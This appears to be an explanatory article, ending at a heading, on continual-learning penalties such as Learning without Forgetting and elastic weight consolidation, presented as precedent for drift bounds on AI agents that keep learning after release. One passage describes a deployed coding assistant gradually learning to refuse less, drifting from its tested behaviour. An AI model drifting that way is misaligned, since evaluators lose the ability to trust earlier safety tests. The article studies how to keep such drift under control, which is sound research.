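# Penalties against forgetting in continual learning as precedents for anchoring AI agents to a reference model

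## Forgetting, and the idea of holding a model close to an earlier version

Continual learning is the training of one model on a sequence of tasks or a stream of data, usually without full access to the earlier data. Neural networks trained this way tend to lose their earlier abilities quickly and almost entirely, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In one family of remedies, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the new training, called the reference model, and adds to the training objective a penalty that grows as the learning model departs from that copy. An output penalty measures the departure in the model's answers, while a weight penalty measures it in the numbers inside the network that produce those answers.

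Developers of language models use a penalty similar to the output penalty in reinforcement learning, and some researchers in AI governance have proposed limits on how far a system that learns after its release may move from the version that passed its tests. The nearest precedent for such limits is continual learning, whose researchers have measured since the 1990s what a network keeps and loses under similar restraints, though mostly on small problems such as classifying images.

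### Why new training overwrites old

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the network stores what it learns in these weights. Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. An algorithm calculates which way to change each weight to lower the loss slightly, changes them all, and repeats this many thousands of times.

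That procedure does not use examples that have left the training set. Every task shares the same weights, so an update that improves the answers on new examples also changes the answers on old ones, and the loss does not measure the damage. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) explains that training on task B changes the weights that matter for task A. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, traced the problem to the same shared weights that let a network generalize to new inputs and cope with damaged ones, so engineers cannot simply stop sharing them.

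Early researchers expected some interference but thought it might be mild. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that in 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues supposed that the many small weight changes for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed otherwise in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 addition facts that involve the number one, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it had learned them thoroughly, and then trained it on the 17 that involve two. By French's account, correct answers on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth round. Roger Ratcliff reported similar collapses in 1990, in networks of several types and sizes.

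People forget more gradually than this. In a 1959 experiment that McCloskey and Cohen used for comparison, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded bit by bit.

Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if the training mixes examples of the two, because the loss then counts errors on both. Lack of room in the network therefore does not explain the difference. A score of zero on the old task also does not always mean that the old ability is gone. In work that French describes, networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn the old material very fast, although later studies found cases where the forgetting was more complete.

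French also gives a geometrical picture that matters for the design of penalties. Each weight is one dimension of a space, so a trained network is a single point, and learning a new task moves that point. Performance on the old task does not seem to decline smoothly with distance, so even a short move may be unsafe. The space seems to contain what French calls "weight cliffs", where a tiny step ruins earlier learning. His main evidence is indirect and comes from an experiment in which minute changes to a very small network's starting weights greatly altered how long it took to learn. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that plain distance between weights measures change in behaviour well.

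### Stability and plasticity

Stability is a model's ability to retain what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn new things. A frozen network is perfectly stable but learns nothing. Ordinary training leaves a network highly plastic, with little stability. Most methods against forgetting give up some plasticity to gain stability.

An average score hides the trade-off between remembering old tasks and learning new ones. As van de Ven and colleagues note, a model that scores 0% on its first task and 100% on its second has the same average as one with the scores reversed, yet the first model has forgotten the old task and the second has failed to learn the new one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore lists separate measures. Forgetting is the best accuracy the model ever had on an old task minus its accuracy now, averaged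 over all the old tasks. Failure to learn is the accuracy that a fresh model reaches on the newest task when trained on all the tasks together, minus the accuracy that the continually trained model reaches on it. A good result on forgetting means little without this second measure, because the model may have failed to learn the new task.

### Output probabilities, policies and KL divergence

Most of the networks discussed here produce output probabilities rather than a single answer. An image classifier gives a probability for each of its labels, and a language model gives one for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, the policy is the rule that determines how likely each action is in each situation. A language model trained this way is a policy whose actions are tokens.

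Fine-tuning means training a network on a new task after it has learned an old one. Developers usually keep the training steps small, which indirectly gives the old abilities some protection. Li and Hoiem (2016) explain in *Learning without Forgetting* that this protection is weak because the shared weights still change, and nothing in the new data guides them on the old task.

To penalize a change in output probabilities, one needs a number for how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, take each outcome, multiply its probability under P by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under P and its probability under Q, and add up the results:

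KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

Suppose that a reference model, faced with a doubtful request, refuses with probability 0.9 and answers with probability 0.1. After further training the model does each with probability 0.5. Then

KL(reference‖new) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

KL(new‖reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It weights outcomes by their probability under the distribution named first, so swapping the two can change its value substantially. If the reference answers one such request in a thousand and the new model answers one in ten, KL(new‖reference) is about 0.37 and KL(reference‖new) is about 0.10. A penalty on KL(new‖reference) reacts more sharply when a model starts to do what its reference almost never did.

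### From made-up inputs to deep networks

The simplest way to reduce forgetting is to mix some old examples into the new training, which is called replay, or rehearsal in early research. French reports that every version tried by then had reduced forgetting. But replay requires the old examples, which may no longer be available. Other groups in the 1990s redesigned the network so that different memories overlapped less, or used two networks, one for fast learning and one for storage.

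In 1995 Anthony Robins found a way around this, which he named pseudorehearsal. Before training on new material begins, the method feeds random inputs to the trained network and records its outputs. Each input and its output form an artificial training example, and together these examples sample the function the network has learned. The network then trains on them along with the new material. French judged that the method greatly reduced forgetting, though it did less well than rehearsal with real examples, and he listed the quality of the artificial inputs as an open problem.

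The output penalty developed from Robins's procedure, pseudorehearsal. Training a network to reproduce its old answers on a set of inputs amounts to penalizing it for changing those answers, and van de Ven and colleagues classify pseudorehearsal as this kind of penalty. They add that random inputs work reasonably well on simple problems, but harder ones need inputs that resemble those of the earlier tasks.

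The modern form of the loss comes from knowledge distillation, a technique with a different purpose. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress a large network, or a group of networks, into a small one that would take less computation to run. The small network trains on the large one's output probabilities as well as, or instead of, the correct labels. The probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW is unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large one's outputs.

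In one variation of that study, Hinton and colleagues removed every image of a 3 from the small network's training material. After they corrected a single setting that made the network choose "3" too rarely, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned most of what it needed from the large network's outputs on other digits. An old model's answers to new inputs could therefore plausibly preserve skills that those inputs do not obviously exercise. But digits resemble one another, and the result does not show that the same would hold for inputs with little in common.

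Distillation in effect trains the small network with a KL penalty toward a fixed model, the large network. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two networks' probabilities, which equals KL(large‖small) plus a quantity that depends only on the large network. Training that lowers the cross-entropy therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

By then forgetting had become a prominent problem again. Studies in 2013 had shown that the newer, deeper networks also forgot catastrophically. In 2016 Li and Hoiem used distillation with a network's own earlier version as the teacher. The same year, Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Further methods followed in 2017, including less computationally demanding ways to estimate which weights matter and a modern version of pseudorehearsal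 in which a second network generates the made-up inputs.

### Agents that keep learning after release

Safety testing mostly assumes that developers freeze a model's weights before testing and releasing it, so the test results hold until the next update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes what happens if the weights keep changing with use. A coding assistant might learn from its users that people who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, and refuse less and less, without anyone having attacked it. A harmful note in an assistant's memory can be deleted, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. In January 2026 the Initiative thought this kind of learning was still fairly distant for the leading models, but some products have already moved towards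 it. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes training a coding agent on its users' interactions and producing a new version every five hours, which leaves little time for testing between versions.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative includes "drift bounds" in its list of responses. Under such a bound, a deployed model would have to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and would be retested if it moved too far. A penalty for departing from the tested version is one way to keep training inside the bound. It gives a weaker assurance than the bound itself, because the penalty is only one term in the training objective and a large enough gain on the new data can outweigh it. The practical questions are how much of a model's tested behaviour such a penalty can preserve and how much useful learning it prevents.

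### Four choices in the design of a penalty

The penalties that continual learning has produced nearly all fit one formula:

total loss = loss on the new data + λ · distance from the reference model

The designer first has to decide whether to compare the model with its earlier version by weights or by outputs. A weight penalty requires estimating how much each weight matters, which van de Ven and colleagues consider very hard to get right because the relation between a deep network's weights and its behaviour is so complex. They think comparing outputs may work better. Outputs are also closer to what a safety tester cares about.

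An output penalty, however, applies only to the inputs used to compare the models. Those inputs may be stored examples of the old tasks, random patterns, the new task's data or, for a language model, text the model has just written. In situations unlike any of these, the model's behaviour can change a good deal while the penalty stays low. This is a serious gap for an agent, since the situations that matter most for safety may be rare in its daily work.

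In continual learning, the reference is often the model as it stood at the end of the previous task, so it moves forward with each new task and small permitted changes can add up. If the model above that refuses nine times in ten becomes one percentage point less likely to refuse in each of forty updates, its probability of refusing falls to 0.5. The KL divergence between neighbouring versions is never more than about 0.0005, and the forty divergences sum to about 0.01, but the divergence between the first version and the last is 0.37. A penalty with a fixed reference would register the whole change, but it would also hold back every improvement made since the first version.

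The strength of the penalty, λ, controls the trade-off between stability and plasticity. Setting it to zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, while at very high values the model hardly learns. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare their penalty to a spring that ties the weights to their old values and is stiffer for the weights that matter more. Li and Hoiem varied λ to plot old-task performance against new-task performance, giving a curve from which a user can pick a point. Theory does not supply the right value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues searched for a good λ by experiment when they trained a network on a series of Atari games. Each game's score showed how much the network had retained. The developer of a deployed agent would need a comparable score for every behaviour the penalty is supposed to protect.

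## Penalizing changes in outputs: Learning without Forgetting

Learning without Forgetting adds a new task to a trained image classifier without using the images it was originally trained on. Those images may be proprietary, lost or too numerous to train on again. Li and Hoiem had in mind cases such as a household robot that recognizes a stock set of objects and must learn the ones in its owner's home, or a safety system that checks for hard hats and must also learn to check footwear. The developer still has the old network, so the method runs it on the new task's images and uses its outputs as training targets.

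### The procedure

In Li and Hoiem's method, tasks share every layer of the network except the last. Each task has its own final layer, which turns the shared layers' output into probabilities for that task's labels. A network that learns to sort photographs into 1,000 object categories and then learns 200 species of bird therefore has two final layers. In the tests, the experimenter chooses which final layer to read, so the network does not need to identify whether a photograph belongs to the old task or the new one.

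The developer begins by running every new-task image through the old network and recording the probabilities it gives to the old labels. Nobody checks whether these are correct. A photograph of a warbler gets some small probability of being a sofa, and the aim is only to keep that probability where it was. Next, the developer adds output units for the new labels, with random starting weights. A warm-up follows, in which the rest of the network stays frozen and only the new units train, until they stop improving. Finally, all the weights train together on the new images, with this loss:

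total loss = L_new + λ · L_old + R

L_new is the ordinary classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct new label. L_old is the output penalty, measured against the recorded probabilities. R is weight decay, a small standard penalty on large weights. Li and Hoiem set the balance weight λ to 1 in most experiments. Each image passes through the shared layers only once to compute both L_new and L_old, so training is only slightly slower than ordinary fine-tuning.

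The warm-up helped plain fine-tuning more than it helped Learning without Forgetting. When a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection learned bird species, fine-tuning left it with 50.9% accuracy on ImageNet if it followed a warm-up and 42.5% if not. Learning without Forgetting scored 54.7% with the warm-up and 53.5% without it. Its advantage over fine-tuning was therefore 3.8 percentage points with the warm-up and 11 without it, mostly because fine-tuning did worse without the warm-up. Claims about how much forgetting a penalty prevents depend heavily on how carefully researchers run the method they compare it with.

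### What the temperature does

L_old is the cross-entropy used in knowledge distillation. With p for the recorded probabilities and q for the current ones,

L_old = −Σ p′ᵢ · ln q′ᵢ

The primes mark probabilities that the method has softened with a setting called the temperature, T:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

The same formula turns q into q′. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Li and Hoiem tried several values on held-out data and chose 2, which means taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to one. If the old network gives three labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the square roots are about 0.95, 0.30 and 0.10. These add up to 1.35, so the softened probabilities are about 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The order stays the same, but the first label is now 9.5 times as likely as the third, down from 90 times.

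Softening helps because a well-trained network often gives one answer a probability close to 1, and the loss then barely reflects the other answers. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network gives one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and gives another 2 the reverse. These tiny probabilities show which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. If later training swapped the two probabilities for one image, the KL divergence between old and new outputs would be about 0.000007 at a temperature of 1, too little to affect training. At a temperature of 2 it would be about 0.003, nearly five hundred times as much.

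At very high temperatures, the loss gives full weight to labels that the old network had all but ruled out, and Hinton and colleagues warn that the network's scores for these labels may be mostly noise. Raising the temperature also shrinks the loss's effect on the network's weights, roughly in proportion to 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by T² when they combine it with a loss on ordinary labels. Li and Hoiem's published formula has no such factor, so changing the temperature in their method also changes the strength of the penalty.

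The exact measure of change seems not to matter much. In Li and Hoiem's tests, the distillation loss did only slightly better than absolute differences, squared differences and unsoftened cross-entropy. The distillation loss penalizes KL(reference‖new) on the softened probabilities, so it rises less sharply in response to new kinds of behaviour than KL(new‖reference) would.

### The original experiments

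Li and Hoiem started from networks trained on either ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 object categories, or Places365, which has about 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They then added one of four new tasks. VOC contains everyday objects and overlaps with ImageNet's categories, Scenes contains indoor scenes and resembles Places365, and CUB requires telling bird species apart by fine detail. Each of these three has between 5,000 and 6,000 training images. The fourth, MNIST, consists of handwritten digits, and they included it because they expected the method to do badly there.

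Most tests used the eight-layer AlexNet, and some used the larger 16-layer VGG. "Learning without Forgetting" compares its method with fine-tuning and with joint training, which uses the old images and labels as well as the new ones and so gives a rough upper limit on performance. The table shows how many percentage points of old-task accuracy each approach lost, averaged over three runs. Its last column compares the method's new-task performance with that of fine-tuning.

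| Network | Old task → new task | Lost with fine-tuning | Lost with Learning without Forgetting | Lost with joint training | New-task score relative to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet → VOC | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet → Scenes | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | +0.8 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet → CUB | 6.1 | 2.3 | 1.7 | +0.7 |
| AlexNet | Places365 → VOC | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
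| AlexNet | Places365 → Scenes | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +1.7 |
| AlexNet | Places365 → CUB | 8.4 | 3.8 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet → MNIST | 10.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| VGG | ImageNet → Scenes | 6.0 | 1.9 | gained 2.2 | +0.3 |
| VGG | ImageNet → CUB | 18.1 | 8.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 |

In every pair except the one with MNIST, the penalty prevented between half and three-quarters of the forgetting that fine-tuning caused, with little or no loss in performance on the new task and often a small gain. The gain was unexpected. Learning without Forgetting suggests that preserving the old outputs keeps the network from overfitting the small new dataset. Freezing the shared layers would have prevented all the forgetting, but would have hurt performance on the new task much more. With Places365 as the old task, the network scored 12.3 points lower on the birds with frozen layers than with the penalty.

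The penalty can probably preserve more than these figures show. Li and Hoiem chose their training settings based only on performance on the new task, and a larger λ would have favoured the old one. They also found that setting λ too high or too low sometimes hurt both tasks.

The losses are largest where the new images least resemble the old. Bird photographs are a poor sample of the scenes in Places365, so the network can keep its recorded outputs on birds while its outputs on streets and kitchens drift. Joint training also lost 1.5 points there, which suggests that some of the loss occurs because the tasks compete for the same weights. MNIST's handwritten digits use very little of what a network knows about photographs, and with MNIST as the new task, the penalty prevented little more than a quarter of the forgetting. Joint training lost almost nothing in that case, so a single network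 could have done both tasks well.

A result from the original work on distillation supports the same conclusion. When Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to match a large one using only images of 7s and 8s, the small network misclassified 47.3% of all test digits. Correcting its bias towards those two answers reduced the error rate to 13.2%, still far above the roughly 1% for networks trained on every digit.

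Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues (2017) describe the problem in general terms in *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning*. The developer wants to control the average change in outputs on old inputs, but the method controls the average change on new inputs. How much information this substitution loses depends on how far apart the two distributions of inputs are. Keeping the average change low on new inputs tends to keep it low on old inputs if the distributions are closely related, but nothing guarantees this if they are not.

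When the old and new tasks are unrelated, the penalty can also impair learning of the new one. In *Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, Aljundi (2019) scored pairs of image datasets for similarity and compared Learning without Forgetting with fine-tuning on the second dataset of each pair. Between similar datasets, such as scenes and human actions, the penalty improved performance on the new task. As similarity fell, the benefit turned into a small loss, and a network trained on flowers and then cars did not reach good accuracy on cars. Aljundi attributes this to the two tasks pulling the shared weights in different directions.

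The results with VGG are worse in absolute terms. On the bird task, the penalty prevented about the same share of forgetting as it had with AlexNet, but fine-tuning did far more damage to VGG, the larger network, and 8.2 points of loss remained. Joint training lost only 0.2 points, so VGG could do both tasks well, but training with the penalty did not find weights that served both. Li and Hoiem suggest that more powerful networks may gain more from seeing the old data, though two networks are too few to establish a trend with size.

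"Learning without Forgetting" also split VOC and Scenes into three parts each and added the parts one at a time, recomputing the targets at every step. Performance on the old tasks declined more slowly than with fine-tuning, but it fell behind joint training as new tasks accumulated.

Li and Hoiem also tested their method on a system that learns while in use, a video tracker that follows an object by repeatedly retraining itself on the frames it has just processed. They replaced the tracker's fine-tuning step with Learning without Forgetting. The tracking score rose from 0.373 to 0.383 over 15 runs, a difference that chance could easily explain. The test measured how well the tracker followed its current object, not what it retained about earlier ones.

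### Why outputs rather than weights

Li and Hoiem also tested the simplest way to keep the weights, rather than the outputs, close to their old values. They fine-tuned with a penalty of ½λ‖w − w₀‖², where w is all the shared weights and w₀ is their original values, and varied λ. On both task pairs they tried, Places365 to VOC and ImageNet to Scenes, the results fell between those of fine-tuning without the penalty and those of a frozen network. Learning without Forgetting gave a better combination of old-task and new-task performance.

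Their explanation is that many small changes to weights can add up to a large change in outputs. A penalty on plain distance is the same for harmless and damaging moves of equal length. A penalty strong enough to prevent the damaging moves therefore also blocks harmless ones that the new task needs. An output penalty lets the weights move any distance as long as the outputs stay the same. The comparison did not include penalties that treat some weights as more important than others.

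Later measurements partly support this reasoning. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) trained an image classifier and tracked how far its weights and its outputs on a fixed set of images moved. The two distances did not consistently rise and fall together. For most of training, larger weight changes from one pass through the data to the next went with smaller output changes. They also trained three copies of a network from different random weights. The copies' weights started far apart and moved further apart, but their outputs were almost the same at the start and followed nearly the same path early in training.

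One of their comparisons is more favourable to weight penalties. Distance from the starting weights rose steadily with distance from the starting outputs, although the ratio between the two changed during training. A penalty that ties a network to a fixed reference also measures distance from a fixed point. But the experiment started from an untrained network, so the result may not carry over to a trained one.

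Benjamin and colleagues also found that a few hundred images were enough to estimate the change in outputs to within a few percent. An evaluator with relevant inputs can therefore need only a small number of them to check how much a model has changed.

### Comparing features or attention maps

Several variants compare values that the old and new networks compute before the final probabilities. In *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Jung, Ju and colleagues (2016) compare features, the numbers that the last hidden layer passes to the output layer. Their method freezes the output layer and penalizes the squared distance between the two networks' features for the same new image. They trained a network on MNIST and then on photographs of house numbers. Its accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.3% to 59.9% with fine-tuning, but only to 97.4% with the penalty. On the house numbers, the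 penalized network scored 83.8%, four points below the fine-tuned one.

Li and Hoiem compared this method with their own. It scored 0.4 to 2.6 points lower on every new task with AlexNet, and neither method was consistently better on the old tasks. They suggest that fixing the features leaves the network less freedom to change than fixing the outputs does.

Rannen Triki and colleagues' method, encoder-based lifelong learning, tries to preserve only the features that the old task needs. After each task, the developer trains an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the features into a short code and then reconstructs them. The autoencoder is trained to keep the information that the old classifier uses. While the main network learns the next task, the method penalizes changes in the codes as well as in the outputs, but features that do not affect the codes can change freely. In experiments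 that started from ImageNet, old-task accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 points across three new tasks, compared with 1.9 points for Learning without Forgetting. Accuracy on the new tasks was 0.2 points lower than with Learning without Forgetting.

Rannen Triki and colleagues also show how such penalties act over time. At the start of training, the new network is a copy of the old one, so the penalty is zero and only the new task drives the changes. They followed a network that had learned flowers, then scenes, and was now learning birds. Its features for flower images quickly moved away from their original values, then came partway back as the penalty grew. A version saved early in training could therefore have forgotten more than the final one.

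*Learning without Memorizing* (Dhar, Singh and colleagues, 2018) adds a comparison of attention maps, which show how strongly each region of an image influenced the score for a label. Two networks can give an image the same probabilities while relying on different parts of it. In one of the paper's examples, the output penalty is 0.09 whether the network bases the answer "dial telephone" on the telephone or on the wrong part of the picture. The method penalizes differences between the old and new networks' maps for the old label that the new network rates highest.

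They tested this in a harder setting, where the network must choose among all the labels it has learned without being told which task an image comes from. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, learned ten categories at a time, adding the attention penalty to an output penalty raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points once the network had learned 40 or more categories. The attention penalty could not replace the output penalty. After the network had learned 60 categories, the correct label was among its top five guesses for 97% of images with both penalties and for 27% with the attention penalty alone.

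### Oren and Wolf's defence of the method

By 2021 many researchers regarded Learning without Forgetting as a weak baseline that worked for two tasks but failed on long sequences. Oren and Wolf (2021), in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, argued that the problem was the networks researchers had used with it. They kept the loss, the temperature of 2 and the balance weight of 1, but removed the warm-up, the weight decay and dropout (switching off random units during training). They also replaced the AlexNet-style network with a wide residual network, a newer design with shortcuts between layers, and varied the training images with random flips, small shifts and colour changes.

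They divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, into as many as 20 tasks, and the larger Tiny-ImageNet into 40. The table gives the average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence. The number in brackets is the average change in a task's accuracy from when the network finished learning it to the end of the sequence.

| Version | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 40 tasks |
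|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-style network with dropout | 31.3% (−54.4) | 25.0% (−50.5) |
| The same network without dropout | 75.5% (−3.1) | 66.9% (−2.8) |
| Wide residual network | 79.4% (−3.7) | 72.6% (−4.5) |
| Wide residual network with varied images | 86.6% (−1.5) | 78.6% (−2.1) |
| Joint training, same network and images | 93.2% (+1.7) | 86.7% (+2.2) |

Removing dropout made by far the largest difference. Oren and Wolf argue that dropout weakens the penalty by applying it to a random selection of weights at each step, regardless of which ones the old tasks need. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Li and Hoiem also used dropout in some layers and saw no such collapse. Li and Hoiem started from networks trained on a million or more images, while Oren and Wolf trained theirs from scratch on a series of small tasks.

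The best version achieved higher final accuracy than every other method in the study, including elastic weight consolidation. Several of the others forgot less but learned the new tasks less well. The comparison favoured Learning without Forgetting in some respects. Oren and Wolf searched for the network that suited it best, but for most of the other methods they used settings from earlier papers, and some of those methods worked poorly with residual networks. All the tasks in a sequence also came from a single collection of photographs, so the new images resembled the old ones. The study refutes the claim that output penalties must fail over long sequences, but it does not test the mismatch between old and new inputs that made the method fail on MNIST.

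Joint training still scored 6.6 points higher on CIFAR-100, although the penalized network had lost only 1.5 points on its earlier tasks. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such gaps in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*. They split a set of photographs at random into four parts, trained networks on one part after another and measured how useful the resulting features were for classifying the whole set. Learning without Forgetting did about as well as a collection of network copies, one saved after each stage, which by construction could not forget anything. Both did worse than a network trained on all the data seen so far. Hess and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to patterns that a network learns only when it trains on the data together. If they are right, a stronger penalty would not close the gap, because the network never learned those patterns.

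## Penalizing changes in weights: elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes to a weight more heavily if the old task depends on it more. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had reason to expect this to work better than penalizing every weight equally, as Li and Hoiem tested. A large network can usually perform a task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so a setting that suits the new task probably exists close to the old one. To find it, training has to keep the important weights nearly fixed and change the others.

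### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat the right values of the weights as unknown and the training data as evidence about them. Bayes' rule starts from a prior, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights before the data arrive. It multiplies this by how well each setting predicts the data, and the rescaled result is the posterior. If the data come in two independent parts, A for the old task and B for the new one, the posterior after A can serve as the prior for B. In logarithms,

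log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) + constant

The first term on the right is minus the loss on the new task. The second term contains all the information about the weights that the old data provide, so a learner that had this term exactly could delete the old data without losing any of that information.

Nobody can calculate that term exactly for a deep network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore approximate the posterior with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the weights at the end of the old training. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a parabola, so the approximation turns the old data into a quadratic penalty. For the width of the bell they use the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to a small change in each weight. They keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which has one number per weight:

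total loss = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (wᵢ − wᵢ,old)²

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y|x) / ∂wᵢ)²

The average is taken over old inputs x and over answers y drawn from the model's own output probabilities. A weight has a high Fisher value if changing it slightly alters those probabilities a lot. In the Bayesian picture, the old data then determine that weight precisely, so the bell curve is narrow. Near a minimum of the old loss, the Fisher information also matches the loss's curvature, but calculating it requires only first derivatives.

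The developer computes the Fisher values once, when the old task ends, and stores each weight's old value and Fisher value. A third task adds a second penalty of the same form. Taken literally, the derivation also determines λ, which equals 1 if the loss and the Fisher values are both summed over all the examples, but in practice researchers tune it.

### An example with two weights

Suppose that a network has two weights, both at 0 after the old task, with Fisher values of 10 and 0.1. The new task pulls each of them towards 1 with a loss of ½(w − 1)², and λ is 1. Each weight then minimizes

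½(w − 1)² + ½F·w²

The slope is zero where (w − 1) + F·w = 0, so w = 1/(1 + F). The first weight settles at 1/11, or about 0.09, and the second at 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The new-task loss, summed over both weights, falls from 1 to 0.42, while the old-task loss rises by an estimated 0.08.

A penalty that treats both weights alike does worse. When its strength is set to give the same estimated increase in old-task loss, 0.08, both weights stop at about 0.13 and the new-task loss falls only to 0.76. Most of the difference comes from the second weight, which the equal penalty restricts even though the old task hardly depends on it.

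### Shuffled digits and Atari games

The first experiments used MNIST's handwritten digits. For each task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose a random shuffle of the pixels and applied it to every image, so the tasks were equally hard but required different solutions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each. With ordinary training, the network quickly forgot the first task. An equal penalty on all weights reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned the new tasks and still performed well on the old ones. Earlier attempts had achieved reasonable results on at most two shuffles, but elastic weight consolidation handled a longer series with only a modest rise in errors.

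They also compared the Fisher values from different tasks to see whether the tasks relied on the same weights. When the shuffle affected only an 8-by-8 square in the middle of the image, two tasks used similar sets of weights throughout the network. When it affected almost the whole image, they used different weights in the early layers but still shared many in the later ones. The penalty therefore allows tasks to share weights instead of simply giving each task its own part of the network.

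In each run of the Atari experiments, an agent that learns from rewards played ten games, drawn from 19 that a separately trained agent could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. The games came in random order and could return later. Scores on each game ranged from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the highest possible total was 10. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1 because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With the penalty, it learned several, though it did not match ten separate agents trained on one game each. Kirkpatrick and colleagues repeated this with ten sets of games and four random starts per set.

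The result may not be due to the penalty alone. The agent also had a separate memory of recent play for each game, some parameters reserved for each game, and a module that recognized which game it was playing. The penalty protected a game only after the agent had played 20 million frames of it. The tuned multiplier on the Fisher values was 400.

To test the quality of the Fisher values, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise spread evenly over all the weights harmed the agent's score more than noise concentrated where the Fisher values were low, so the values contain some information about importance. But when they restricted the noise to changes that should have had no effect according to the Fisher matrix, it did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low values. They concluded that the method underestimates the importance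 of some weights.

### The link to output penalties

The same penalty follows from the KL divergence, without any appeal to Bayes' rule, as Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, show. Suppose that training changes each weight by a small amount Δᵢ. The KL divergence between the old and new outputs is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so its slope at that point is zero. For small changes, the main term is therefore quadratic:

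KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ · Δᵢ · Δⱼ

The entry Fᵢⱼ of the full Fisher matrix is the average product of the derivatives for weights i and j. Dropping every term in which i and j differ leaves ½ · Σ Fᵢ · Δᵢ², the elastic weight consolidation penalty. KL(new‖old) has the same quadratic approximation, so the direction of the divergence matters only for larger changes.

A weight penalty of this kind is thus a local estimate of a penalty for changing the model's outputs on the old inputs. Elastic weight consolidation makes this estimate without storing those inputs, whereas Learning without Forgetting measures the actual change in outputs, but on the new task's inputs. *RL Forgets!* (2026) similarly replaces a KL constraint on old data with a penalty on weight movement.

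The estimate is accurate for small changes. For example, if a model refuses a doubtful request with probability 0.9 and one weight sets the log-odds of refusing, that weight's Fisher value is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If training lowers the probability to 0.89, the log-odds fall by 0.106 and the estimated divergence is ½ × 0.09 × 0.106², or about 0.00051. The true value is about 0.00052.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Batra, Karuturi and colleagues applied the quadratic formula to LLaMA-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. They used Fisher information from data on the model's aligned behaviour to predict how much of that behaviour further training would destroy. Across 30 tasks, the predictions matched the measured damage with an R² of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit. The diagonal approximation agreed less well with the full Fisher matrix, with an R² of 0.887.

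### Large moves and interacting weights

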